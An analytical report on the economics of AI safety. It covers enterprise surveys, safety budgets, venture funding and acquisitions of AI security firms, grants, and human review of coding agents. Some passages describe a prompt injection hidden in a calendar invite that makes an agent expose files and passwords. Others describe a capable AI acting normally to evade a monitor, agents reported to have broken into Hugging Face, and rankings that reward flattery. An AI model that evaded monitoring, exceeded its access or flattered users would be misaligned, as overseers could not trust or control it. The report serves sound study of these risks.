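These questions did not limit respondents to one obstacle or measure how much more AI they would use if it disappeared. A respondent could have selected security in December and cost in May without changing their mind. The American samples are also small. With 204 respondents, chance can move a result by about 7 percentage points in either direction, even if the sample is representative.

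A better survey might include, for each obstacle, the question "If this obstacle vanished tomorrow, how many more tasks would you give to AI next year?" The obstacle with the largest answer would be a direct estimate of the bottleneck, though people often predict their own behavior poorly.

Official statistics give a different picture because they include many small firms. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers businesses of all sizes, the share that had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 5.4 percent in February 2024. In McKinsey's survey for 2023, 55 percent of respondents' organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Firms that didn't use AI most often told the Census Bureau that it didn't apply to their business. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office,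 surveys firms that considered AI but didn't adopt it, and their most common reason has been a lack of expertise.

These official figures mostly describe the period before agents were common, so they don't contradict what McKinsey found in 2025. But they suggest that security was never the bottleneck for the typical small business, which hadn't yet found a use for AI. Large firms are still ahead. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of organizations scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year among those with at least $1 billion in revenue, and stayed at 22 percent among smaller ones. A theory that explains safety spending by security worries therefore applies mainly to large firms, though those firms have most of the money.

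### Budgets for responsible AI

McKinsey's survey of about 500 organizations also asked how much they expected to invest in responsible AI, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. Stanford HAI's chart gives these shares, grouped here into wider bands:

| Annual revenue | Under $5 million | $5–25 million | $25 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 80% | 18% | about 2% |
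| $1–10 billion | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| $10–30 billion | 44% | 43% | about 13% |
| $30 billion or more | 18% | 41% | 41% |

Large companies spend more in dollars, but possibly less relative to their size. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is about 0.08 percent of revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $2 million is 0.4 percent, nearly five times the share. The smaller share may not mean weaker protection, because a large company can write one policy for 100,000 employees.

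The survey results don't reliably show whether these budgets have grown. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that most organizations in the previous survey, which covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, planned to invest more than $1 million in the coming year. Among companies with over $10 billion in revenue, about as many were in the highest spending group as in the lowest. The newer results split those companies into two size groups, and only the larger group leans clearly toward high spending. Spending may have grown, or the earlier survey may have hidden the same difference by averaging the two groups together.

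Between the two surveys, the share of organizations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 percent. If the samples are comparable, the drop is too large to be chance, and it happened while security worries were high, as the bottleneck explanation predicts. But adopting a policy can require little spending. Blake cites a 2026 report by the security company Delinea in which 99.7 percent of security and technology leaders had a formal policy on which data AI agents may use, though companies often had no technical controls to enforce it.

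KPMG's cybersecurity figures are closer to a record of spending plans. In the last quarter of 2025, half of American leaders planned to spend $10 million to $50 million on cybersecurity in the coming year. The share planning to spend $10 million to $49 million was 63 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and apparently 55 percent in the second. The share rose while security was the main worry and seems to have fallen once attention turned to cost. Spending may not have followed the same pattern, because a company that raises its budget from $40 million to $60 million leaves the range and lowers the share.

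The average planned AI investment in KPMG's American survey also rose, from $124 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $207 million in the first quarter of 2026, and then stayed near that level, at about $202 million. KPMG doesn't publish the average security budget, so outsiders can't tell whether security's share of AI budgets rose or fell.

Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reported in October that nearly four in five chief executives considered AI a top investment priority for the next three years. KPMG's own announcement emphasized that they were making cybersecurity their top investment priority. If cost had replaced security as the bottleneck by then, security spending had not yet fallen as a result. Companies may have kept spending on security to keep old approvals valid, or security may still have been limiting adoption for many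 of them.

Companies may lack knowledge and training for responsible AI more than they lack money. When McKinsey asked what obstacles they faced in implementing responsible AI measures, 59 percent of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, up from 51 percent a year earlier, and 48 percent named resources or budgets. A company that can't hire people who know how to test an agent may have an unspent safety budget and many projects awaiting approval, so its spending would be a poor measure of how much it wants those approvals.

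### Inaccuracy first, autonomy later

The McKinsey survey also asked which AI risks organizations considered relevant and which they were actively working to reduce:

| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 points |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 points |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 points |
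| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 11 points |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 points |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 6 points |

Companies have made the most progress on inaccuracy, where 71 percent were taking action, up from 55 percent a year earlier. Wrong answers quickly annoy customers and cost money, so the reason to prevent them is obvious. McKinsey wrote that the gap between awareness and action was especially large for intellectual property and privacy, but in Stanford HAI's figures, the gap is largest for autonomous or unintended actions.

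This result is odd because most of these organizations want to use agents, and an accident such as an agent deleting the wrong database would stop a project. It may be partly because the risk was new to many companies. McKinsey had not asked about it the year before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The risk may also be technically harder to reduce, because an agent can go wrong in ways that nobody listed, whereas a company can check a chatbot's answers against a list of correct ones.

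Many companies rely on people to check agents' work. In early 2026, according to KPMG's press release, 63 percent of American organizations required human validation of agents' outputs, up from 22 percent a year earlier. In KPMG's slides, the share planning such checks was 57 percent, and it was 52 percent in the second quarter. Human checking is a safety expense, but companies record it as ordinary wages. A company that replaced its checkers with monitoring software might therefore report a larger safety budget while spending less on safety overall.

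Nearly all of this is deployment assurance. Even "autonomous or unintended actions" usually refers to an agent misusing a company's files or accounts, and only indirectly to one escaping human control in a way that threatens the public. The companies in these surveys mostly buy AI rather than develop the most capable models, so it would be strange if they funded much catastrophic-risk research. But if they insist on agents that stay within their permissions, developers have a reason to study how to keep them there.

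Companies' own incidents don't explain the increase in policies very well. The share of organizations reporting an AI incident was 8 percent in both surveys. Stanford HAI also reports that the share of these organizations with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, but this group is only about 40 organizations (8 percent of 500). Companies could have reacted to incidents elsewhere, since the public AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

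Sixty percent of organizations said that the European Union's data protection regulation influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 43 percent named the EU's AI Act. McKinsey sees the motive for this work shifting from compliance to business value. Yet the share of organizations reporting no regulatory influence fell from 17 to 12 percent. The newer survey added two technical standards to the list of possible answers, which could account for some of that fall, but there is little evidence here that regulation has become less important.

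### Whether responsible AI pays for itself

McKinsey found that organizations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to credit AI with more than 5 percent of their operating profit. It concluded that such investment is "a key enabler of sustained value creation", but the comparison mixes companies of very different sizes. If the conclusion were true, companies would have a reason to keep paying for responsible AI even after security was no longer an obstacle.

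Suppose a survey covers 100 companies with at least $30 billion in revenue and 400 with less than $1 billion. Based on the shares in the budget table, 41 of the large companies and about 8 of the small ones spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. Suppose also that this spending has no effect, and that 20 percent of large companies and 5 percent of small ones get more than 5 percent of their profit from AI, perhaps because large companies have more data and better engineers.

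| | Companies | Successful with AI | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $25 million or more | 49 | 8.6 | 18% |
| Spend less | 451 | 31.4 | 7% |

With these invented success rates, companies that spend heavily are two and a half times as likely to succeed, even though their spending has no effect. Large companies really are ahead in using AI, however. In McKinsey's August survey, 54 percent of organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of smaller ones.

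Causation could also run the other way, because a company that earns a lot from AI has more to lose from a failure and more money to prevent one. McKinsey's high performers mitigate more risks than other companies, but they are also more than twice as likely to devote over 15 percent of their technology budget to AI. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey argues that budget alone doesn't explain their advantage, because they also redesign how people work and measure the results. That is reasonable, but these other differences make it even harder to tell what responsible AI contributed.

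KPMG's global survey contains a similar result that has little to do with safety. Of the companies that could fully see their AI operating costs, 15 percent reported established returns, compared with 3 percent of those that couldn't. Well-managed companies probably do many sensible things at once, so almost any one of them will appear profitable in a survey.

Reports of specific benefits also need careful interpretation. Between McKinsey's two surveys, the share of organizations that said responsible AI policies had improved their operations rose from 32 to 36 percent, but the share that had such policies also rose, from 76 to 89 percent. Among organizations with policies, the share reporting improved operations fell slightly, from about 42 to 40 percent, while the share reporting fewer incidents rose from about 22 to 28 percent, which is more encouraging. Sixteen percent of all respondents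 said their policies had delayed products, and 19 percent said theirs had brought products to market faster.

PwC (2025) asked 310 American business leaders about the biggest benefits that organizations "can gain" from responsible AI. Their answers show what they believe about organizations in general, and their own companies may have gained nothing. Executives who expect responsible AI to bring benefits could still budget more for it.

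A better test would compare companies of similar size that already spend similar amounts on AI. McKinsey's earlier survey found such a group in companies with over $10 billion in revenue, which were about equally likely to be at the top and the bottom of the responsible AI spending scale. If the high spenders in that group deployed more agents and earned more from them than the low spenders over the next few years, the case that responsible AI is profitable would be much stronger.

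## Venture capital, acquisitions and grants for AI safety

Companies that use AI rarely disclose what they spend on safety. Outside funding is easier to trace because venture investors, security firms, donors and governments often announce how much they pay and what they want in return.

A venture fund makes money only if a start-up sells its product or finds a buyer for the company, whereas donors and governments can pay for research that nobody would buy. If bottlenecks in adoption drive most safety spending, we would expect investors to fund deployment assurance as long as security worries hold AI back, and to leave most catastrophic-risk research to donors and governments.

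### How much venture capital goes to safety

Nobody publishes an official total for investment in AI safety start-ups. The broadest unofficial estimate, Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025*, puts investment in "safety tech" at $1.1 billion in 2025, up 39 percent from $792 million in 2024. Paladin commissioned the research and invests in security companies, so it benefits if the market looks large.

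Safety tech used to mean products that protect people from harmful content, contact or conduct online. Paladin's latest edition adds risks from AI systems that act on their own, so some of the growth may come from the new definition. There is some evidence of this in its employment figures. Paladin counts more than 40,000 jobs in the industry, but like-for-like employment at existing firms has grown by only 2 percent since 2024. Other new jobs came from expanding into areas such as digital identity, fraud and AI safety.

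AI safety, security and assurance was the largest category, with more than $927 million. If that figure covers 2025 alone, it is about 84 percent of the total, which leaves about $170 million for everything else, including the age checks that Britain, the EU, Australia and more than 20 American states now require.

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* reports $258.7 billion of venture capital for AI firms in 2025. Paladin's total is about 0.4 percent of that.

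AI safety's share is even smaller than this, because Paladin also counts products such as age checks and fraud protection. The market research site New Market Pitch uses a narrower definition in *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026). It counts only companies whose main business is reducing harms and failures from AI, and only disclosed rounds of at least $300,000.

| Safety investment in 2025 | Amount | Compared with all AI venture capital |
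|---|---|---|
| All safety tech (Paladin) | $1.1 billion | 0.43% |
| AI safety, security and assurance (Paladin) | $927 million | 0.36% |
| AI safety companies (New Market Pitch) | $626 million | 0.24% |

Most of these companies sell deployment assurance, so the share for catastrophic-risk research must be much smaller still. The table leaves out the safety research that AI developers do themselves, such as the work that accounts for 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute. It also leaves out what large companies spend on AI from their own funds. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment within the EU could have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the world's AI venture capital that year.

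The growth rates don't clearly show whether a safety bottleneck or a general AI boom is driving investment in AI safety. AI venture capital rose from $123.6 billion in 2023 to $258.7 billion in 2025, an average of about 45 percent a year, so safety tech's 39 percent growth in 2025 is unremarkable. New Market Pitch reports that funding for AI safety companies grew faster, by 70 percent, from $369 million in 2024 to $626 million in 2025. But the 2025 deals in its *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* add up to only $544 million, which would make the growth 47 percent.

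### What the start-ups sell

A few large rounds dominate these totals. In the first five months of 2026, AI safety companies raised about $439 million, compared with $96 million in the same months of 2025. Two companies, LMArena and Goodfire, raised $150 million each. Without them, the 2026 figure would be $139 million.

The table below sorts the ten rounds of at least $30 million on New Market Pitch's two lists, which together cover January 2025 to May 2026, and adds two rounds from outside those lists. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes a company that checks AI agents' add-ons for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. Irregular, which tests frontier models for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025.

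| Main product | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against attacks on models and agents | Noma Security ($100m), AIR Security ($50m), Keycard ($38m), Virtue AI ($30m) | $218m |
| Monitoring and control of a company's AI use | Airia ($100m), WitnessAI ($58m), Aurascape ($50m), JetStream Security ($34m), Fiddler AI ($30m) | $272m |
| Comparison of models by users' preferences | LMArena ($150m) | $150m |
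| Interpretability, the study of how models work inside | Goodfire ($150m) | $150m |
| Security testing of frontier models | Irregular ($80m) | $80m |

Many of these companies sell several products, so the boundaries are rough. Compliance software is missing because its rounds were small. For example, Modulos, which helps companies follow the EU's AI Act and technical standards, raised $10.9 million. Most 2024 rounds were also smaller, though Protect AI, a start-up that secures AI models, raised $60 million that August.

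Goodfire and Irregular seem the most likely to help with catastrophic risks, and they received $230 million, or about 26 percent of the money in the table. This probably overstates the funding for catastrophic-risk research, since both companies also have to satisfy paying customers. The figure also depends heavily on Goodfire. New Market Pitch includes Goodfire in its total for early 2026 but omits it from its list of first-quarter deals, although the company announced its round in February. Airia is also a doubtful case because its $100 million came from its own co-founder, which is weak evidence of what outside investors wanted.

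### Security firms buy the start-ups

Investors can also earn a return when a start-up is sold to a larger company. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* (2025) counts eight purchases of AI security start-ups by established security firms in 18 months, worth more than $2 billion in total. Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, used estimates for some prices, and company accounts give different figures for two of them.

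Forrester lists Palo Alto Networks' acquisition of Protect AI at $650 million. The buyer's annual report (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) puts the purchase price at $634.5 million, with $607.4 million in cash and $27.1 million in share awards for work already done. Palo Alto Networks issued another $79.4 million in awards that Protect AI's staff would earn by staying, which brings the total cost to about $714 million.

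The gap is larger for Lakera, whose software screens the inputs and outputs of language models. Forrester put the price at about $300 million, but the buyer, Check Point (2026), reported paying about $190 million in net cash. That figure excludes the cash Lakera already held and may exclude payments to staff. Cisco never announced a price for Robust Intelligence, which tests AI models for weaknesses, so Forrester's $500 million remains an estimate. With the two corrected prices, Forrester's eight deals total about $2.4 billion.

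More purchases followed in 2026. SailPoint, which manages who may access a company's systems, bought Entro, a start-up that secures AI agents, for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). The largest AI security purchase with a known price came in December, when F5, whose products manage and protect network traffic, said it would buy the AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). F5 expects to complete the purchase in early 2027 if regulators approve.

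| Buyer | Start-up | Announced | Price | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | About $500m (estimate) | Testing of AI models |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | $634.5m | Security for AI models |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | $180m | Protection while a model is in use |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | About $190m | Screening of models' inputs and outputs |
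| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | About $260m | Monitoring of employees' AI use |
| SailPoint | Entro | June 2026 | $200m (reported) | Security for agents |
| F5 | Zenity | December 2026 | About $700m | Security for agents |

These sums are large for young companies but small for the security industry. CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Zscaler, a network security company, for $43.9 billion, about 18 times the combined price of Forrester's eight deals.

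Purchase prices are also a poor measure of safety spending. Most of the $700 million for Zenity will go to its shareholders, who can spend it on anything. Adding the purchase price to venture funding would count the same company twice. A high price encourages investors to back the next start-up, but by itself it pays for little new safety work.

Acquisitions can make investment in AI safety appear to fall. According to New Market Pitch, start-ups that mainly sell guardrails, software that blocks harmful inputs and outputs, raised about $51 million in 2024, $21 million in 2025 and nothing in the first five months of 2026. Forrester had predicted that large security firms would build guardrails into products their customers already use, and New Market Pitch also finds them inside broader products. Companies may therefore be buying more protection than before from fewer independent suppliers,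 although we would also expect funding to decline after a bottleneck has eased.

AI developers have started buying companies too. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to acquire Promptfoo, which makes open-source software for testing AI applications. In October, Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, whose technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while an AI system works with it. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* that companies already used Opaque's technology in working AI systems. This technology could help a developer win customers such as hospitals and banks that won't expose their records to an AI model.

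### Worry about agents or a general boom

The first purchases came too early for worry about agents to be the main reason. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence more than a year before McKinsey's survey found that security was the most commonly named obstacle to scaling agents. *The Great AI Security Gold Rush*, an anonymous list of deals from Security Careers Help, dates four of the eight purchases listed by Forrester to September 3–16, 2025. At the time, Forrester called the security of generative AI "today's problem" and "agentic" AI "just around the corner", though it also wrote that agents had already arrived.

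Companies also had security worries besides agents at the time. On September 16, CrowdStrike announced that it was buying Pangea, and Check Point announced that it was buying Lakera. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025), Pangea helped companies monitor how employees use outside AI tools, and Lakera sold similar products. An employee can leak a customer list by pasting it into a chatbot, even if no agent is involved. CrowdStrike (2025) listed agents in its own announcement as one of many items, along with data, models and employees' AI use.

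By early 2026, buyers were focused mainly on agents. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that Check Point, Sophos, Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks announced agent-related acquisitions in February. *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap* (Kovar, 2026) describes Cisco's plan to buy WideField, which tracks the activity of people, software and AI agents. WideField had announced an $11.3 million funding round only the previous October.

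F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI in 2025 and agreed 15 months later to pay nearly four times as much for Zenity. Check Point bought Lakera and then, within five months, Cyata, whose software finds a company's AI agents and controls what they can do. Both buyers already owned products that protect language models, so they evidently thought agents needed additional protection.

Venture deals changed in a similar way. New Market Pitch's descriptions of what start-ups sell mention agents for 2 of the 12 companies listed in the first half of 2025, 6 of 16 in the second half, and 3 of 5 in the first quarter of 2026. These numbers are small, and start-ups like to describe their products in fashionable terms. Virtue AI's 2025 entry mentions testing and guardrails but not agents. When Fortinet bought the company a year later, *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*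 (Kerravala, 2026) presented the deal as agent security.

The general boom surely helped, since it gave buyers money and prompted their customers to ask about AI. Forrester thought security firms mainly wanted to avoid being the only major one "without an AI security story". A firm with this motive might buy a start-up before customers demanded its product. Some purchases at the time had little to do with making AI safe. CRN's *10 Big Cybersecurity Acquisition Deals In 2025* (2025) attributes much of the activity both to securing AI and to using AI to defend computer networks.

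But a boom alone doesn't explain the timing, because spending on security seems to have followed the use of AI in business rather than the amount invested in AI. AI venture capital was $257.3 billion in 2021, almost exactly the same as in 2025, and no comparable rush to buy AI security start-ups followed. Few companies let employees or customers talk to a language model in 2021, so security firms had much less to protect.

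Interest in buying AI security companies didn't fall when running costs began to limit companies' use of agents in mid-2026. F5 made its offer for Zenity months later, and CrowdStrike has also moved to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, which monitor and test AI systems. Buyers care about several years of future sales, so one difficult budget year might not change their plans. It is also unclear from the surveys whether security had stopped being a bottleneck. The purchases are therefore consistent with the idea that investment rises when security worries hold AI back, but they don't yet show that it falls afterward.

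### Donors and governments

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on this research over five months.

Coefficient Giving also made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI developer could pay for such an investigation itself, but the public would have less reason to trust the result because the researchers would depend on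 the developer as a customer.

The UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests frontier models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The project offers researchers up to £1 million each to study how to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had selected its first 60 projects.

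Some donors fund policy work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals in 2026 on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI development safer, for example by evaluating models independently or verifying that the great powers were keeping an agreement. A start-up could probably sell such work only to governments. The foundation and its partner, Macroscopic Ventures, planned to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

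AI developers' own grants fund work closer to their business. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, the problem its Superalignment team was working on. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for customizing models. One suggested project is to make a model better at defending computers without making it much better at attacking them.

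Thinking Machines had recently released two models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous, so research that makes open models safer would also make them easier for the company to release. The credits also introduce researchers to the company's product. A grant program like this is unlikely to be purely philanthropic, though that doesn't make the research less useful.

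The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger donor. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and to technical work on making society more resilient to AI, without setting how much each would receive.

There is no reliable annual total for these grants. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, draws on public sources, so it can't include grants that funders keep private. The grants described here are mostly in the tens of millions of dollars, far less than the price of Zenity. But a grant to Redwood pays for research directly, whereas most of Zenity's price goes to its owners, so the two sums don't measure how much safety work each will produce.

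### Donors' money depends on AI sales too

Donors can fund research that has no customers, but their wealth may depend on AI companies that need customers. According to Stan, the next $40 billion a year in funding depends on two stock market listings, presumably Anthropic's and OpenAI's. That would be about 36 times Paladin's figure for all safety tech in 2025. The $40 billion is a projection, and people who get rich from AI may give to other causes or keep their money.

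Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80 percent of their value within two years. Chen suspects that donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have much of their money in AI, like the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation. A donor with half of its wealth in AI companies would lose 40 percent of the total in such a crash. One commenter on Chen's questions reported an estimate from Claude that the chance of a crash was 10 percent, and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything.

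Another commenter thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding could be much less useful then. If AI progress stalled, researchers would have more time before systems became dangerous. But a company's value can also collapse because a rival overtakes it or a government shuts it down, and AI could keep improving in either case. Safety research would then lose funding while it was still urgently needed.

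When AI becomes easier to deploy, customers have less reason to pay for assurance, but AI companies are likely to become more valuable and their shareholders richer. Philanthropic funding for safety could therefore grow, although donors who own shares in AI companies may be reluctant to fund work that could slow those companies down.

### Safety's share of research papers

More money for safety should eventually produce more research. Stanford HAI counted papers on responsible AI at six leading conferences and found 1,521 in 2025, up 19 percent from 1,278 in 2024. Security and safety was the largest topic, with 641 papers, up 23 percent.

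Responsible AI research has grown mainly because AI research as a whole has grown, and its share of all accepted papers has barely changed. In 2025 it made up about 8 percent of papers at each of the four general AI conferences, AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Stanford HAI describes this share as flat since 2019, although at AAAI it was around 13 percent in 2024.

The 8 percent includes work on privacy, fairness and explaining models' decisions. About 42 percent of the responsible AI papers at the six conferences were on security or safety. If the share was similar at the four general conferences, about 3 percent of all their papers were on security or safety, and even fewer were on catastrophic risks.

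Conference papers are an imperfect measure because Stanford HAI finds them by keyword, and AI companies publish much of their safety work on their own websites or not at all. The number of American papers fell by exactly half, from 788 to 394, in a year when American AI firms attracted about three-quarters of the world's AI venture capital. A change in how Stanford HAI counted the papers seems at least as likely as a real drop. Even so, the figures show no sign that the surge in investment in AI security drew a larger share of researchers into safety.

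### Whether commercial tools help against larger risks

Investors' money would matter more for catastrophic risks if the methods and staff it pays for also helped to reduce those risks. Defenders of commercial safety tools argue that they do, because a company that learns to supervise thousands of ordinary AI agents gains experience it will need to supervise dangerous ones. Critics answer that customers pay to keep hackers out and prevent embarrassing answers, and that these problems have little to do with an AI system that works against its own developers.

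Zenity is a good example for the defenders. Otto describes an attack in which an agent reads a calendar invitation, follows an instruction that someone has hidden in it, and exposes files and passwords. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, wrote that "every step was permitted, but the intent was not followed." The same description would fit an agent that misused its permissions to pursue a goal of its own. Catching either agent requires working out what it is supposed to be doing, which Zenity's software tries to do.

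A hijacked agent isn't trying to fool the monitor. F5 plans to use Zenity's information about each agent to define normal behavior for its own controls. An agent that understood this could behave normally until it had a chance to do serious damage. A product might therefore do very well against the attacks customers face today but poorly against a capable AI system hiding its intentions.

Customers also accept failure rates that would be far too high for a catastrophe. Suppose a monitor stops 99 percent of attacks, and a company faces 1,000 attacks a year. About ten get through, and the company cleans up after them. If a single success would be catastrophic, the chance of at least one in 1,000 independent attempts is

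1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

For that chance to fall to 1 percent, the monitor could miss only about one attempt in 100,000. Ordinary customers have little reason to pay for that improvement, so commercial development of the method may stop at the point where further work matters most for catastrophic risks.

Other commercial tools are easier to apply to catastrophic risks. Software like Lakera's can recognize malicious requests, and developers use similar filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. Opaque's hardware protection keeps data secret during use, and the same approach could help protect a dangerous model from thieves. In both examples, the commercial and catastrophic threats come from people, which is probably why the methods transfer so well.

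LMArena is the critics' best example. New Market Pitch counts its $150 million as AI safety funding, the same amount as Goodfire's. LMArena has people compare two models' answers and ranks the models by which answers they prefer. The ranking is useful for choosing a chatbot, but a model can climb it by pleasing people, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers more highly. A developer that trained its models to rank highly would risk repeating OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o.

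The evidence on staff is weaker. Forrester observed that security firms bought start-ups partly for their experts, many of whom had doctorates. Palo Alto Networks gave Protect AI's staff $79.4 million in additional share awards for staying, which gave them a reason not to leave for a nonprofit. Virtue AI's founders include Dawn Song and Bo Li, university researchers who had studied how to make AI systems secure and trustworthy before they started selling that work. Their careers show academics moving into commercial security. Defenders would need examples of people moving from commercial security into catastrophic-risk research, and nobody seems to have counted them.

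## Coding agents and how much people check their work

AI agents have spread furthest in programming, so it offers the best early view of how people handle safety checks once agents are easy to deploy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface, and no other field for more than a few percent. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which draws on the programming site's yearly surveys.

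### The checks on a coding agent

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its payment software. The agent may need a person's approval before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. The company also restricts the agent's access to limit the damage from a bad action, for instance by letting it change a copy of the software but not open customers' records. Automated tests then run the new code and compare its results with the correct ones. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to the company's shared code, and a colleague reviews it before merging it. After release, engineers monitor the software for crashes or wrong charges and can reverse the change.

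Access limits and tests take little effort per change once they exist. Approval and review repeatedly take up someone's time, so they are the checks most likely to limit an agent's output as it gets faster. A company can then release more code by paying for better ways of checking, which adds to safety spending, or by checking less, which does not.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic found that, among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 percent of them with full automatic approval. The share was over 40 percent by the time users reached 750 sessions.

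Anthropic also measured how often users interrupted Claude during a turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users who approve fewer actions are overseeing the agent differently, but not necessarily less.

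Requiring users to approve every action is also a weaker check than it sounds. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93 percent of requests. Most actions are harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them, but someone who clicks yes that often may stop reading the requests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thinks constant requests are unsafe because users tire of them. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow an action, though he noted that it would not have prevented the action in 11 percent of cases.

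People could also save their attention for the actions that matter most. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If software could reliably identify these, people would have to approve only 8 of every 1,000 actions.

Anthropic's explanation warrants caution. The company benefits when customers let its agent work longer, and it used these results to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. Someone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February must have averaged about five sessions a day. Such keen users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck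 or doing too much.

More worryingly, Anthropic also found that people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks on its public interface, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. Following every step of a long task is impractical, but mistakes in long, complex tasks are also likely to be hard to find.

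### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

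The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues' output in the same months to control for general trends. They attributed roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at once, so they couldn't tell how much of it was due to AI. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median code change grew from 35 to 61 lines.

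The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The table gives these shares as approximate numbers of pull requests, with the early 2025 volume set at 100.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
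|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed automatically | 19 | 260 |

Automated review replaced human review for a growing share of changes. People still reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment, and the records don't show how carefully, if at all, the reviewers read those changes.

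Even so, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues took these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but did not rule out a slower one.

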